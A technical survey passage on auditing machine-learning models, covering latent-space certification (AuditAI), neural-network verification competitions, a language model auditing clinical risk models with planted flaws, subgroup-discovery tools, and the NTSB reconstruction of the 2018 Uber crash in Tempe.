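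In this example, interval bound propagation can certify a range of up to about 0.167 on either side of zero, while the classifier is correct up to 0.25. The method can underestimate the safe range but never overestimates it. A certificate from a correct calculation is therefore reliable, but a failure to certify may mean only that the bounds were too loose, so an auditor shouldn't report it as a fault in the model. Finding the exact minimum is NP-hard, and the time needed can grow very quickly with the size of the network. Bharadhwaj and colleagues used CROWN-IBP, a variant with tighter bounds.

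### Results on four image collections

The researchers trained and tested classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of objects, and on chest X-rays, faces and pictures of towers. They measured the "verified error", the share of test images for which the proof fails. The table gives this percentage for ranges of increasing width. The widths are relative to a reference width that the researchers chose for each collection.

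| Test | 25% of reference | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, average of 100 classes | 20 | 51 | 57 | 89 |
| X-rays: pneumonia | 2 | 12 | 24 | 43 |
| X-rays: edema | 3 | 14 | 22 | 41 |
| X-rays: fracture | 4 | 14 | 22 | 42 |
| Faces: turn of the head | 1 | 20 | 37 | 48 |
| Faces: expression | 1 | 13 | 29 | 58 |
| Towers: clouds | 2 | 14 | 32 | 44 |
| Towers: brightness | 1 | 18 | 35 | 49 |

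Each column comes from a classifier trained for that width. In a separate experiment, Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested a classifier trained for the 50% range at several widths. For the turn of the head, its verified error was 0.5% at a quarter of the reference width and 20% at half. An auditor who required 95% accuracy would accept the narrower range and reject the wider one. The ImageNet averages are harder to use because they hide large differences between classes. Even at the narrowest width, the proof failed for 7% of images in the best class and 41% in the worst.

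In their main comparison, Bharadhwaj and colleagues report that AuditAI can certify larger variations, measured as distances between images, than classifiers trained to withstand small pixel changes. The variations are 25% larger on ImageNet, 22% larger on chest X-rays, 19% larger on towers from the LSUN collection and 24% larger on faces. They give no breakdown for the last three figures, and the first is doubtful.

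In the paper's introduction, the 25% figure applies at a verified accuracy of 88%. In its results, the gain is 20% at a verified error of 88%, and 17% at a verified error of 50%. The results fit the table better, because an accuracy of 88% would need a verified error of 12%, and the table's lowest average for ImageNet is 20%. If so, the comparison at 88% is between two classifiers whose proofs both fail for about seven images in eight.

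Other accounts of the work add to the confusion. The project's web page, *AuditAI*, attributes the 25% to pixels and reports a 20% gain in the latent code. NVIDIA's blog post *Auditing AI Models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications*, which has the same title as the paper, also reports a gain of around 20%. But the paper's own figures are 20% of the latent code's usual value for AuditAI and 0.21% for the pixel-based method, a factor of about 95. Someone probably misread "20%" as "20% larger".

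These numbers do not show that AuditAI covers everything the older method does. A pixel-based certificate covers every small change to an image, including random noise, while a latent-space certificate allows larger changes, but only those the latent code can represent.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested whether AuditAI's certificates still held when they changed the brightness of tower pictures directly in the pixels. Of 1,000 certified images, they counted 96 as vulnerable to attack at the narrowest range and 85 at a range three times as wide. They take this as evidence that the certification is robust. It seems a poor result for something called a proof, since nearly one certificate in ten doesn't carry over to real changes in brightness. The true number may be lower, though, because they identified the vulnerable images with CROWN-IBP, which can prove that an image is safe but can't prove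 that an attack on it exists.

### Whether the generated images are realistic

A certificate over a range of generated X-rays is worth little if real X-rays don't look like that. Bharadhwaj and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to tell real chest X-rays from generated ones. The workers saw each pair for two seconds and earned 50 cents for ten pairs. Up to half the reference width, they were right about 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing. At twice the reference width they were right more than 70% of the time, and the researchers concluded that ranges this wide don't belong on the spec-sheet. (Their introduction puts the limit of realism at 62% of the reference width instead of 50%.)

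The workers were not radiologists, and an image can look like an X-ray to a layperson even if it shows a lung that no patient could have or lacks the signs of the disease it is supposed to show. As a better check for such flaws, the researchers ran an existing pneumonia detector, trained on real patients, on 1,000 generated images at each of four widths. Its accuracy fell from 85% at a quarter of the reference width to 75% at the full width. Some of the errors must be the detector's own, but the drop suggests that the labels on the generated images become less reliable as the range widens.

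### From certified samples to a range for users

Each proof applies to one image. The auditor encodes the image, takes an interval of ε on either side of its code, and checks the classifier over that interval. Users want to know whether the classifier will work on a new image, which these proofs don't establish.

The spec-sheet answers with a single range for each unit test. To calculate it, Bharadhwaj and colleagues average the intervals of all the training images and add one standard deviation at each end. If the codes of the training images have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the range runs from

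μ − ε − σ to μ + ε + σ

The user encodes a new image and, if its number falls within the range, can decide to trust the classifier.

This step breaks the proof. Suppose there are three training faces, with turns of −1, 0 and 1, and the auditor has certified all turns within 0.2 of each. The mean is 0 and the standard deviation is about 0.82, so the spec-sheet gives a range from −1.02 to 1.02. A face with a turn of 0.5 is inside this range but isn't certified, because the nearest certified intervals end at 0.2 and begin at 0.8. The certified intervals cover only about 41% of the published range. A face with a turn of 1.1 is certified but outside the range.

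A real collection has thousands of images, so their intervals would probably overlap and fill these gaps. But each proof changes only the turn of one face and keeps the other numbers in its code fixed. A new person with the same turn but a different beard, skin tone or background has a different code, so the proof for the first face doesn't apply. Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that the range concerns only one dimension, but still offer it as a basis for deciding whether to use the model.

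The formula also depends very little on how good the classifier is. The width of the range is 2ε + 2σ, and σ measures only how varied the training images are. The average includes every training image, even those for which the proof failed. With the same encoder and the same ε, an excellent classifier and a useless one would get the same range, and their spec-sheets would differ only in the verified error listed next to it.

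That verified error supports a statistical claim about deployment. If the proof succeeds for 98% of test images and new images come from the same source, the classifier should be right on about 98% of them or more. Ordinary test accuracy supports the same kind of claim, and both claims can fail when the source changes.

A user could also run the proof on the new image. Unlike the spec-sheet, this would show whether the classifier's answer is stable around that image. It wouldn't show that the answer is correct, because the user doesn't know the ground truth for a new X-ray.

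Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested a change of source by training classifiers on one collection of chest X-rays, CheXpert, and testing them on 5,000 images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). AuditAI's accuracy was 84% for pneumonia and 86% for edema, compared with 80% and 81% for the pixel-based method. The standard deviations are 3 to 5 points, about as large as the gains, so the advantage is modest. The researchers' explanation is that more of the new images are likely to fall within the verified range. But they don't report how many did, or whether the classifier was more accurate on those images than on the rest. That comparison would have tested the spec-sheet directly and is the most important experiment missing from the paper.

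### What the proof takes for granted

The 30-degree specification never appears in the results. Bharadhwaj and colleagues report the turn of the head in units of the latent code, not degrees. An auditor could convert between the two by photographing people with their heads at measured angles and recording the latent code the encoder produces for each picture. Without such a conversion, a user who knows that a camera will capture faces turned by up to 30 degrees can't tell whether the spec-sheet covers them.

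The dimension also has to match its label. The researchers used existing techniques to find the directions in the latent space that correspond to pose or expression. If the "pose" direction also darkens one side of the face, the certificate covers turning and shading combined and may not cover turning alone. NVIDIA acknowledges that AuditAI is only as interpretable as its generative model, and that human experts have no direct part in the audit. The training data also limits the generative model. If few of the training images showed headscarves, the latent space may represent headscarves badly, and a proof over that space would not reveal the problem.

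Another assumption is that the encoder is accurate, because the proof starts from the code it assigns to the image. If the encoder gives a face turned 25 degrees the code for one turned 10 degrees, the auditor's proof will be correct only for the face turned 10 degrees.

The auditor needs the designer's cooperation, both to get the model's weights and to have the model trained with the specifications in mind. Bharadhwaj and colleagues write that a thorough audit calls for a clear separation between development and testing, but they give this up to make the proofs practical. A regulator with legal powers could obtain the weights of a finished product, but it couldn't make the manufacturer rebuild the product around a shared encoder. AuditAI therefore suits a company checking its own models better than it suits an outside auditor.

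### What verifiers could do by 2025 and 2026

Research teams compare their verification tools on shared problems in an annual competition. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report the results of seven tools on 25 sets of problems. A tool solves a problem either by proving that the network meets the specification or by finding a counterexample, an input for which the network violates it.

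The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines bound propagation with splitting. The small network from earlier shows why splitting helps. Interval bound propagation couldn't certify the range from −0.2 to 0.2, but the auditor can check each half separately. Between −0.2 and 0, the second term is always zero, so the worst case is 0.6 − 0 − 0.5 = 0.1. Between 0 and 0.2, the first term is at least 1, so the worst case is 1 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.3. Both results are positive, so the whole range is certified. Splitting requires extra computation because a hard problem may need a huge number of pieces.

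Three of the problem sets join a generative model to a second network and include the generated images in the proof, a step AuditAI avoided in 2021. In one set, the generator draws a road with a vehicle at a given distance, and the other network has to estimate that distance. Another set uses slanted handwritten digits, and the third uses a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. α,β-CROWN solved every problem in these sets (21, 72 and 60 respectively). A problem counts as solved if the tool either proves that the model meets the requirement or finds a counterexample, and the road problems produced 9 proofs and 12 counterexamples.

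Results on other image classifiers are more mixed. Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN solved all 18 problems for VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, although some of those problems allow only a single pixel to change. It solved 87.5% of the problems for a mid-sized network on small ImageNet pictures, but only 62.5% for two small vision transformers, a newer type of network, even though each has fewer than 80,000 parameters. The type of network and the width of the input range evidently matter as much as size.

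The ranges can be extremely narrow. MetaRoom is a set of problems that test whether a classifier still recognises an object when an indoor robot's camera moves slightly. It calculates the views from a detailed 3D scan, so its angles are real camera angles. But the rotations are on the order of 0.00025 degrees, and AuditAI's example of 30 degrees is 120,000 times larger. Proofs about large movements usually depend on a generative model to simulate the movement, rather than on real geometry.

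Researchers have also applied verifiers to language, in a limited way. In a set of problems called safeNLP, a language model converts sentences into lists of 30 numbers, and a small network decides, for example, whether someone is asking if they are talking to a robot. The specification is a box around the numbers for several rewordings of the same sentence. α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 problems, with 433 proofs and 647 counterexamples. As in AuditAI, the proof begins after the encoding step, so it covers the small network but not the language model. A counterexample may not correspond to any sentence a person could write.

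To address the gaps between sampled inputs, *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) divides the latent space of a driving model into regions and verifies the controller over each one, including under changes in brightness and motion blur. This avoids AuditAI's averaging step, but the regions still lie in a generative model's latent space. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) treats this dependence as a basic limitation because the specification is only as good as the generative model's representation of real-world changes. It recommends that people check both the changes and the counterexamples.

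Labels are not a problem when a network's inputs are physical quantities. The competition includes the 45 small ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Their five inputs describe the state of the aircraft, so an engineer can write a specification without a generative model. The original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2025, three tools solved all 186 problems with a limit of about two minutes per problem. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* shows how to run these checks from MATLAB, a widely used engineering program, starting with its 2026 release.

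A certificate also depends on the verifier being free of bugs. In one competition set, each of the 50 problems has a hidden counterexample, so any claimed proof is false. α,β-CROWN, whose developers designed the set, found all 50 counterexamples, but CORA claimed 18 proofs and NeuralSAT, which came second overall, claimed 12. Neither lost points for this under the strict scoring rule. When Kaulen and colleagues allowed a tolerance of one millionth for rounding differences between computers, the number of incorrect results rose by 18 for CORA and 12 for NeuralSAT.

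The organisers can settle such disagreements more easily than Fujitsu's framework could determine where the pedestrian was. If one tool reports a proof and another produces a counterexample, the organisers run the network on the counterexample to check it. An auditor who relies on a certificate could similarly check it by running a second verifier, preferably one built by a different team.

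## Searching one model for flaws nobody specified

AuditAI can cover every point in a range of head turns, but only because someone decided in advance that head turns mattered. Often nobody knows which inputs a model handles badly, so the auditor has to search for them. The auditor can query the model with made-up inputs and look for odd behaviour, or take a test set with known answers and look for subgroups (parts of the data defined by one or more features) where the model makes unusually many errors.

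### A language model as the auditor

*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026) tested whether a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, could find faults in clinical prediction models using queries alone. Liu and Yang trained eight models on data from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in 36 countries. Each model used 25 facts about a patient, such as age, blood pressure and level of consciousness. Four models predicted death within six months, and four predicted death or dependency at six months. They ranged from logistic regression, which is close to a points score, to a neural network.

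Each model's output is the log-odds of the outcome, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), where p is the predicted risk. Liu and Yang made three flawed copies of each model by adding a term to this output:

- **Subgroup under-prediction.** They subtracted 1.0 for patients who met two or three conditions, such as women who had lost half their field of vision. This turns a predicted risk of 50% into 27%.
- **Reversed direction.** They added −2(f(x) − f(x₀)), where f(x) is the original output for a patient and f(x₀) is the output for the same patient with one risk factor set to a reference value. If drowsiness had raised the log-odds by 0.8, it now lowered them by 0.8.
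- **Implausible step.** They added or subtracted 1.0 above a cut point. One model, for example, suddenly lowered the predicted risk of death for everyone over 78.

They mixed these 24 flawed models with the eight clean ones and gave all 32 random names. The auditor, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could send code to a calculator that returned a model's predictions, but it had no access to the model's weights, to files or to the internet. It audited each model three times in separate sessions. Audits took a median of 16 minutes and 12 calculator calls.

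Liu and Yang fixed the judging rules before any audit and had a program apply them. In a last review before the first run, they found that their tool's error messages could reveal the flaw by showing the layer that added it. They fixed this and recorded every call. No call in these 96 audits was an attempt to look inside the model or the tool.

Liu and Yang didn't tell GPT-6 Astra that they had planted flaws, so it had no information about whether a model had one or where it was. But they did ask it to look for three kinds of problem, the same three kinds they had planted. They accept that their test can't show what GPT-6 Astra would find without that hint.

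### What it found

GPT-6 Astra found the under-predicted subgroup in 24 of 24 runs, the reversed direction in 21 of 24 and the implausible step in 24 of 24. A reported subgroup counted as a match if at least half of the patients in either it or the planted subgroup were in both. All three misses were on one model, in which Liu and Yang had reversed the effect of a visuospatial disorder. That effect was originally 0.29, the smallest of those reversed, and the others ranged from 0.44 to 1.75.

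The total of 69 out of 72 runs, or 96%, overstates the evidence. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the result rests on 24 models. Liu and Yang put the 95% confidence interval at 80% to 99%.

They also wrote a fixed audit script, which found all 24 flaws. None of its 45 reports failed their check, but this was almost guaranteed because the script and the check measured problems in the same way. They also knew the three kinds of flaw when they wrote the script, and they gave it a list of ten established risk factors, whereas GPT-6 Astra had to identify risk factors from its own knowledge. Even so, an early version of the script found no planted subgroups in a trial on simulated outcomes, and they had to improve it before the test. If someone can name the likely faults, a script is probably the better choice, since it is cheaper and easier to check. A language model would be more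 useful for faults that nobody had thought to put in the script, but this test didn't include any.

GPT-6 Astra also described each model as a formula. These formulas matched the models' outputs closely, with an average R² of 0.976 (1 would be a perfect match), compared with 0.959 for a formula fitted by an analyst. But they had a median of 128 terms, too many for a doctor to take in at a glance, compared with the analyst's 42.

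### Why a failed check doesn't make a report false

Across the 96 runs, GPT-6 Astra listed 1,132 problems. The program could check 1,089 of them, and 655 of those (60%) failed. Liu and Yang had expected at most 10% to fail.

A report passed the check only if the model showed the reported behaviour on average, with a size of at least 0.25 in log-odds. Many true reports fail this check. If a model's output jumps by 0.15 at age 70, a report of that jump is correct but fails because the jump is too small. If the output jumps by 0.8 for one patient in five and not at all for the others, the average jump is 0.16, so a report of it also fails, although the problem may be serious for those patients.

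After seeing the results, Liu and Yang sorted the failed reports into three groups. "Smaller" means the model showed the reported behaviour on average, but its size was below 0.25 and at least half the reported size. "Some patients" means the reported behaviour held for at least 5% of the training patients.

| Kind of problem | Reported | Not checkable | Passed | Failed: smaller | Failed: some patients | Failed: not found |
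|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 921 | 0 | 378 | 409 | 50 | 84 |
| Direction | 156 | 43 | 22 | 0 | 29 | 62 |
| Subgroup | 55 | 0 | 34 | 3 | 0 | 18 |
| All | 1,132 | 43 | 434 | 412 | 79 | 164 |

About three quarters of the failed reports therefore described something the model really did. The program found no trace of the behavior described in the other 164, which are 15% of all the checkable reports. Some of these may be true for the one patient profile that GPT-6 Astra constructed, and others may be mistakes.

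Reports about direction were the least reliable. The program checked 113 of them and could not find 62. It passed 22, and at most one of those was about something other than a planted reversal, since 21 runs had correctly named one.

Most of the step reports came from two types of model, gradient-boosted trees and explainable boosting machines, whose outputs consist of steps by design. There were around 20 reports per run on these models, compared with 1.5 on the logistic regressions. A small step in such a model is real, but a reviewer might not want to correct it.

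This leaves the user with a lot of sorting to do. GPT-6 Astra listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 runs on clean models. In 68 of the 69 runs where it found a planted flaw, it listed that flaw first, which would help a lot if the user knew that the model had a serious flaw. But on the clean models, the first problem it listed passed the check in only 6 runs, and in 11 the program couldn't find the problem at all.

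"Clean" means only that Liu and Yang planted no flaws in the model. These models learned from real, noisy data and may have faults of their own, but no list of them exists, so nobody can say how many of the reports a doctor would want to act on. Liu and Yang suggest having the language model propose problems and a program check each one before a person reads it. This seems right, but the program should measure small and local effects as well as averages.

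### Searching a test set for weak subgroups

GPT-6 Astra judged the models against medical knowledge, without access to patients' outcomes. Subgroup search tools instead use the correct answer for every record, and no medical knowledge, to look for groups in which the model is wrong more often.

*Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) presents a tool called Slice Finder and illustrates it with a model that predicts from US census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. The model's average loss, a penalty that grows as its predictions get worse, is 0.35, but its loss is 0.22 for women, 0.41 for men and 0.56 for people with doctorates.

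Slice Finder starts with every group that has one condition, such as "sex = male", after dividing numbers such as age into ranges. It compares the loss in each group with the loss among everyone else and calculates an effect size:

√2 × (loss inside − loss outside) ÷ √(variance inside + variance outside)

If the two variances are equal, this is the difference measured in standard deviations. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Groups above a chosen threshold then go through Welch's t-test, which estimates whether the difference could be due to chance.

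Slice Finder needs to measure both the size of a difference and its statistical significance. With 10,000 people inside the group and 10,000 outside, a difference of 0.03 standard deviations would be statistically significant at the 5% level even though it hardly matters. In a group of five people, a large difference may be due to chance.

Slice Finder reports any group that passes both tests and doesn't divide it further. It adds a second condition to the groups that failed, then a third, and stops when it has found as many groups as the user asked for. This keeps the results short and readable, but it can hide the worst part of a group. If the model does badly on men and much worse on men over 60, Slice Finder may report only "men".

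Chung and colleagues also tried a decision tree, which repeatedly splits the data in two. It was less accurate at finding faults they had planted, because its groups can't overlap. It also produced some groups that would be hard to use, such as one defined by four conditions that contained seven people.

On the census data, three of the first five groups from the main search were married people (14,065), husbands (12,463) and wives (1,406). The husbands and wives together number 13,869, so they are nearly the same people as the married group.

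*Visual Auditor* (Munechika, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tackles this repetition by drawing Slice Finder's results as a map. Each group is a dot whose size shows how many records it has and whose colour shows how badly the model does on them. Lines join groups that share many records, which would make the overlap among the married people easy to see. To keep the map readable, Visual Auditor allows at most two features per group. Two of the eight subgroups that Liu and Yang planted needed three features to define, so a tool with this limit could at best have reported broader groups containing them.

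Chung and colleagues mention that Slice Finder can also compare two models by searching for groups in which a new model does worse than the old one. This is useful before an update, but it won't flag people both models get equally wrong, so it can't detect a systemic failure.

### Scoring and pruning in SliceLine

Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, object that Slice Finder can miss the most interesting groups because it stops dividing a group once it has reported it. Their tool gives every group a single score and guarantees to find the highest-scoring ones, at least down to the number of conditions the user allows. The score is

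α(e_S ÷ e − 1) − (1 − α)(n ÷ |S| − 1)

where e_S is the average error in the group, e is the average error overall, n is the number of records and |S| is the size of the group. The first part rewards high error and the second penalises small size. The user sets the balance with α, which was 0.95 in many of their experiments.

If a model has an overall error rate of 10% on 10,000 records, a group of 1,000 with an error rate of 30% scores 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 9 = 1.45. A group of 100 with an error rate of 50% scores 0.95 × 4 − 0.05 × 99 = −1.15, and SliceLine discards it because the score is negative. The formula is reasonable for deciding where to collect more training data, but a hospital might care more about a small group of patients for whom the model is wrong half the time.

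SliceLine can avoid checking most groups because adding a condition never makes a group larger or adds errors to it. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 records, and a group of 1,000 contains only 20 errors. By default, SliceLine ignores groups with less than 1% of the records, or fewer than 100 in this case. No subgroup of at least 100 records can get a positive score, even if it contains all 20 errors, so SliceLine can drop the group and skip all its subgroups. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) applies the same search to images with recorded attributes, such as a person's gender and how much of the person is hidden from view.

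Pruning makes very large searches possible. On 192 million advertising records, SliceLine started with about 75.6 million one-condition groups, of which only 209 were large enough to keep, and it searched groups defined by up to six conditions in under 45 minutes. But pruning reduces coverage, the share of the relevant inputs that an audit examines. On data of that size, a minimum group size of 1% excludes a group of 1.9 million records.

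### False alarms from many comparisons

Suppose a model has no weak subgroups and its test data has 20 yes/no features. The features form 20 × 19 ÷ 2 = 190 pairs, and each pair defines four subgroups, for a total of 760. If the auditor tests each subgroup at the 5% level, about 38 will look weak by chance. With three features per subgroup, there are 9,120 subgroups and about 456 false alarms. Many subgroups share records, which doesn't change these averages but makes false alarms cluster, so several similar findings may come from one chance pattern in the data.

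Chung and colleagues calculate that even eight independent tests at the 5% level have a 34% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the 5% by the number of tests. For 760 tests, the threshold for each subgroup is about 0.007%. A subgroup with a given weakness would need roughly five times as many records to reach that threshold, so the correction removes false alarms but also misses real faults.

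Slice Finder uses alpha-investing, a method that starts with a budget of permitted error, uses up some of it on every test and adds some back after each discovery. Slice Finder tests groups with few conditions and many records first, an order that is meant to produce real discoveries early and so leave more of the budget for later tests. Unlike Bonferroni's correction, alpha-investing doesn't require the auditor to know the number of tests in advance.

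Sagadeeva and Boehm leave such a correction out of SliceLine. They argue that false discoveries are unlikely because the tool reports only a few large groups and a person inspects them. Large groups do reduce the risk, but choosing the few highest scores out of thousands also favours groups that scored high by chance in this test set. An auditor can check for this by retesting the reported groups on new data. If 38 subgroups looked weak by chance, only about two of them would look weak again at the 5% level.

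In Liu and Yang's study, GPT-6 Astra listed 601 relationships in the clean models that aren't on the study's list of established risk factors. Only 11% held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs. Keeping only the 103 that the training data also supported raised the share to 33%. A plain statistical scan did about as well after the same check, at 30%.

### When nobody has recorded the features

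These searches need features to combine, which a folder of photographs may not have. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes models that learned to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays partly from the presence of chest drains, which doctors insert as treatment. Such a model can miss patients who haven't been treated yet, who most need the diagnosis. A search for "no chest drain" would find the problem only if someone had labelled the drains.

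Domino gets around this in three steps. First, a network trained on images and captions converts each image into a list of numbers, so that images with similar content get similar numbers. Domino then clusters the images by these numbers together with the model's predictions and the correct labels, which tends to put similar mistakes in the same cluster. Finally, it looks for a phrase whose numbers are close to the cluster's and offers it as a description.

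Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 cases in which they had arranged the data or the model to produce a known weak subgroup. Domino found the subgroup in 36% of cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and gave its exact name in 35%. Because it still missed nearly two thirds of the subgroups, an empty result from such a tool is only weak evidence that the model has no such flaws.

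### Whether people draw the right conclusions

Domino outputs a set of images, and a person still has to decide what they have in common. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues asked 15 computer science students to do this for a model that detects objects in photographs. Each student saw 12 sets of up to 20 images and wrote down which kind of image the model seemed to handle badly. The sets came from Domino, from a similar tool called PlaneSpot, or from a random selection of the model's mistakes.

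The researchers then collected other images that matched each description and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted a conclusion as correct if accuracy was more than 20 percentage points lower than on images of the object in general. 73% of the conclusions from Domino were correct, compared with 49% of those from PlaneSpot and 35% of those from random mistakes. Only the difference between Domino and the random mistakes was statistically significant.

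These percentages cover 136 of the 180 conclusions. The researchers couldn't find 15 matching images for the other 44, so the study provides the least evidence about rare kinds of image.

A set of images that looked consistent was no more likely to lead to a correct conclusion. When at least 15 of the 20 images fitted the student's description, 60% of the conclusions were correct, compared with 61% for the two tools overall. Johnson and colleagues suspect this is because the tools look for mistakes. Suppose a model recognises 70% of stop signs, with or without snow. It would miss 300 signs in 1,000 snowy photographs, and a tool could easily show a user 20 of them. The user would then wrongly conclude that snow was the problem.

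Students who saw the same set often disagreed. For sets from Domino and PlaneSpot, all three students gave the same description only a quarter of the time, and each gave a different one 30% of the time. Testing each description on new images, as the researchers did, would settle most of these disagreements, and an auditor should do this before anyone spends money on a fix.

Other evaluations are less informative. Munechika and colleagues asked four data scientists and engineers at Fiddler AI to try Visual Auditor, a tool that several of the company's employees had helped develop. The participants rated its help in understanding bias at 6.75 out of 7. But the published ratings cover usability and usefulness, not whether their conclusions about the models were correct.

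Few practitioners seem to search for flaws automatically. For *Zeno*, Cabrera, Fu and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 people who build or manage machine-learning systems. Eleven made up their own inputs to probe their models, and only two were exploring automated ways to discover errors. Eight wanted to test specific behaviours but did not.

### Newer search methods

Research in 2025 tried to reduce the labelling work and check more of the results. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Ijner and colleagues, 2025) studied language models that mislabel toxic comments, such as those about one demographic group. The method picks out the errors it is least sure about, and a person judges whether they belong to the same pattern. For several subgroups, it reached competitive accuracy with 2% to 10% of the labels. However, people had defined these subgroups beforehand, so the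 test shows that the method can fill in a known pattern with fewer labels, but not that it can recognise a new one.

*HiBug2* (2025) returns to listing combinations of attributes and drops those with too few examples. *FailureAtlas* (2025) argues that such methods can search only the test set they are given, whose coverage may be uneven. It explores new prompts for text-to-image models instead of sorting through existing results. This extends the search to cases that nobody collected, but it takes a lot of computation because the model has to generate an image for every prompt.

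In *GH-ESD* (2025), a language model suggests what might cause an object detector to fail, a second model finds matching objects in the images, and a statistical test checks whether the detector makes more errors on them. This is close to the division of labour that Liu and Yang recommend. It also addresses the weakness that Johnson and colleagues found, because each explanation is tested against the errors before it counts as a finding.

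### The chance of missing a rare fault

Suppose that a model fails on one input in 100,000, and that an auditor tries 100,000 inputs at random. The chance that a single query misses the fault is 0.99999, so the chance that all of them miss it is

0.99999¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

The auditor would therefore have a 37% chance of finding nothing. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 300,000 queries. If the model makes ten million predictions in use, it will fail about 100 times.

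Subgroup search does worse here, because test sets are usually smaller. A set of 30,000 records, the size of the census data, has a 74% chance of containing no example of such a fault. Even if it contains one or two, SliceLine can't report them as a group because they fall below its minimum size.

Choosing queries deliberately can help a lot. In one of Liu and Yang's models, the reversed effect of unconsciousness changed the predictions for only about 1% of patients, yet GPT-6 Astra found it in all three runs. An auditor can take any patient, change that one input and see whether the predicted risk goes down, so it doesn't need to come across an unconscious patient.

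This works less well when a fault depends on many inputs at once. With 20 yes/no features there are 1,048,576 possible inputs, so an auditor could try them all. With 60 there are about 1.15 × 10¹⁸, and trying them all at a million queries a second would take more than 36,000 years. Even a query that hits the fault is useful only if the auditor can tell that the answer is wrong. GPT-6 Astra could do this for unconsciousness because it is common medical knowledge that unconscious stroke patients are at higher risk.

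## Faults between the parts of one system: the 2018 Tempe crash

A driving system has several components that pass results to one another, and it can fail because of how they interact. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The car, a Volvo XC90 with an automated driving system that Uber was developing, was travelling at about 44 mph (70 km/h). An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency.

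The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates transport accidents. Its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from Uber's system log, Volvo's recorders, videos of the road and the operator, and records of what her phone was streaming. This amounts to a global-view audit of one car's components, although investigators did it by hand after the crash.

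### The last six seconds

The car had one lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. Uber's software used their data to label each object as a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian or "other", and then predicted where it would go. It usually predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane, while it treated an "other" object as stationary. Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using that object's earlier positions.

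The table combines the system's log with the NTSB's analysis of the video of the operator. "Left lane" means the lane to the left of the car's lane.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path | Response of car or operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 44 | – | – | Operator looks down |
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None | – |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | Stationary | – |
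| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary | – |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along left lane | – |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along left lane | – |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | – |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along left lane | – |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in car's lane | Car plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In car's lane | One-second braking delay begins |
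| About 1 | – | Bicycle | In car's lane | Operator looks up |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In car's lane | Delay ends, alert sounds, car plans to slow gently |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Operator turns the wheel |
| 0.7 after impact | 37 | – | – | Operator brakes |

Radar detected Herzberg early enough and estimated her speed. The problem began 0.4 seconds later, when lidar registered her as a new object of unknown type. Each time Uber's software gave her a new label, it discarded her earlier positions and was left with only one, which can't show movement. Someone walking at 1.4 metres a second moves about 2 metres sideways in a second and a half, so the discarded positions would have been enough to show that she was crossing the lanes rather than travelling along them.

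A correct label might not have been enough either, unless it stayed the same. The software didn't account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, so it could predict her crossing only from her measured speed, and only if it kept labelling her a pedestrian.

An auditor inside the car could have flagged a discrepancy 5.2 seconds before impact, when the object's classification changed from "vehicle", based on radar, to "other", based on lidar. If the label of an object in the road keeps changing, that is a good reason to slow down, whichever label is right. Whether such a check would be practical depends on how often the labels of harmless objects also change.

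The first public account gave a slightly different sequence. In May 2018, Fortune (2018) reported the NTSB's preliminary finding that the sensors had identified Herzberg first as an unknown object, then as a vehicle and then as a bicycle. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, contains both versions. Its timeline starts with "vehicle", but its text gives the first label as "other". The text is probably based on the lidar detections and omits the earlier radar detection.

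### The braking delay and the disabled Volvo system

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which the car could avoid a collision only by braking harder than 7 m/s² or by changing its braking faster than 5 m/s³. Uber had programmed a one-second delay in emergencies so that the car wouldn't brake violently for false alarms. During that second, the software rechecked the hazard and the operator was supposed to take over, but the system didn't alert her.

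After the delay, the car would brake hard only if it could still prevent the collision within those two limits. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow gently, even if braking hard would have made the impact less severe.

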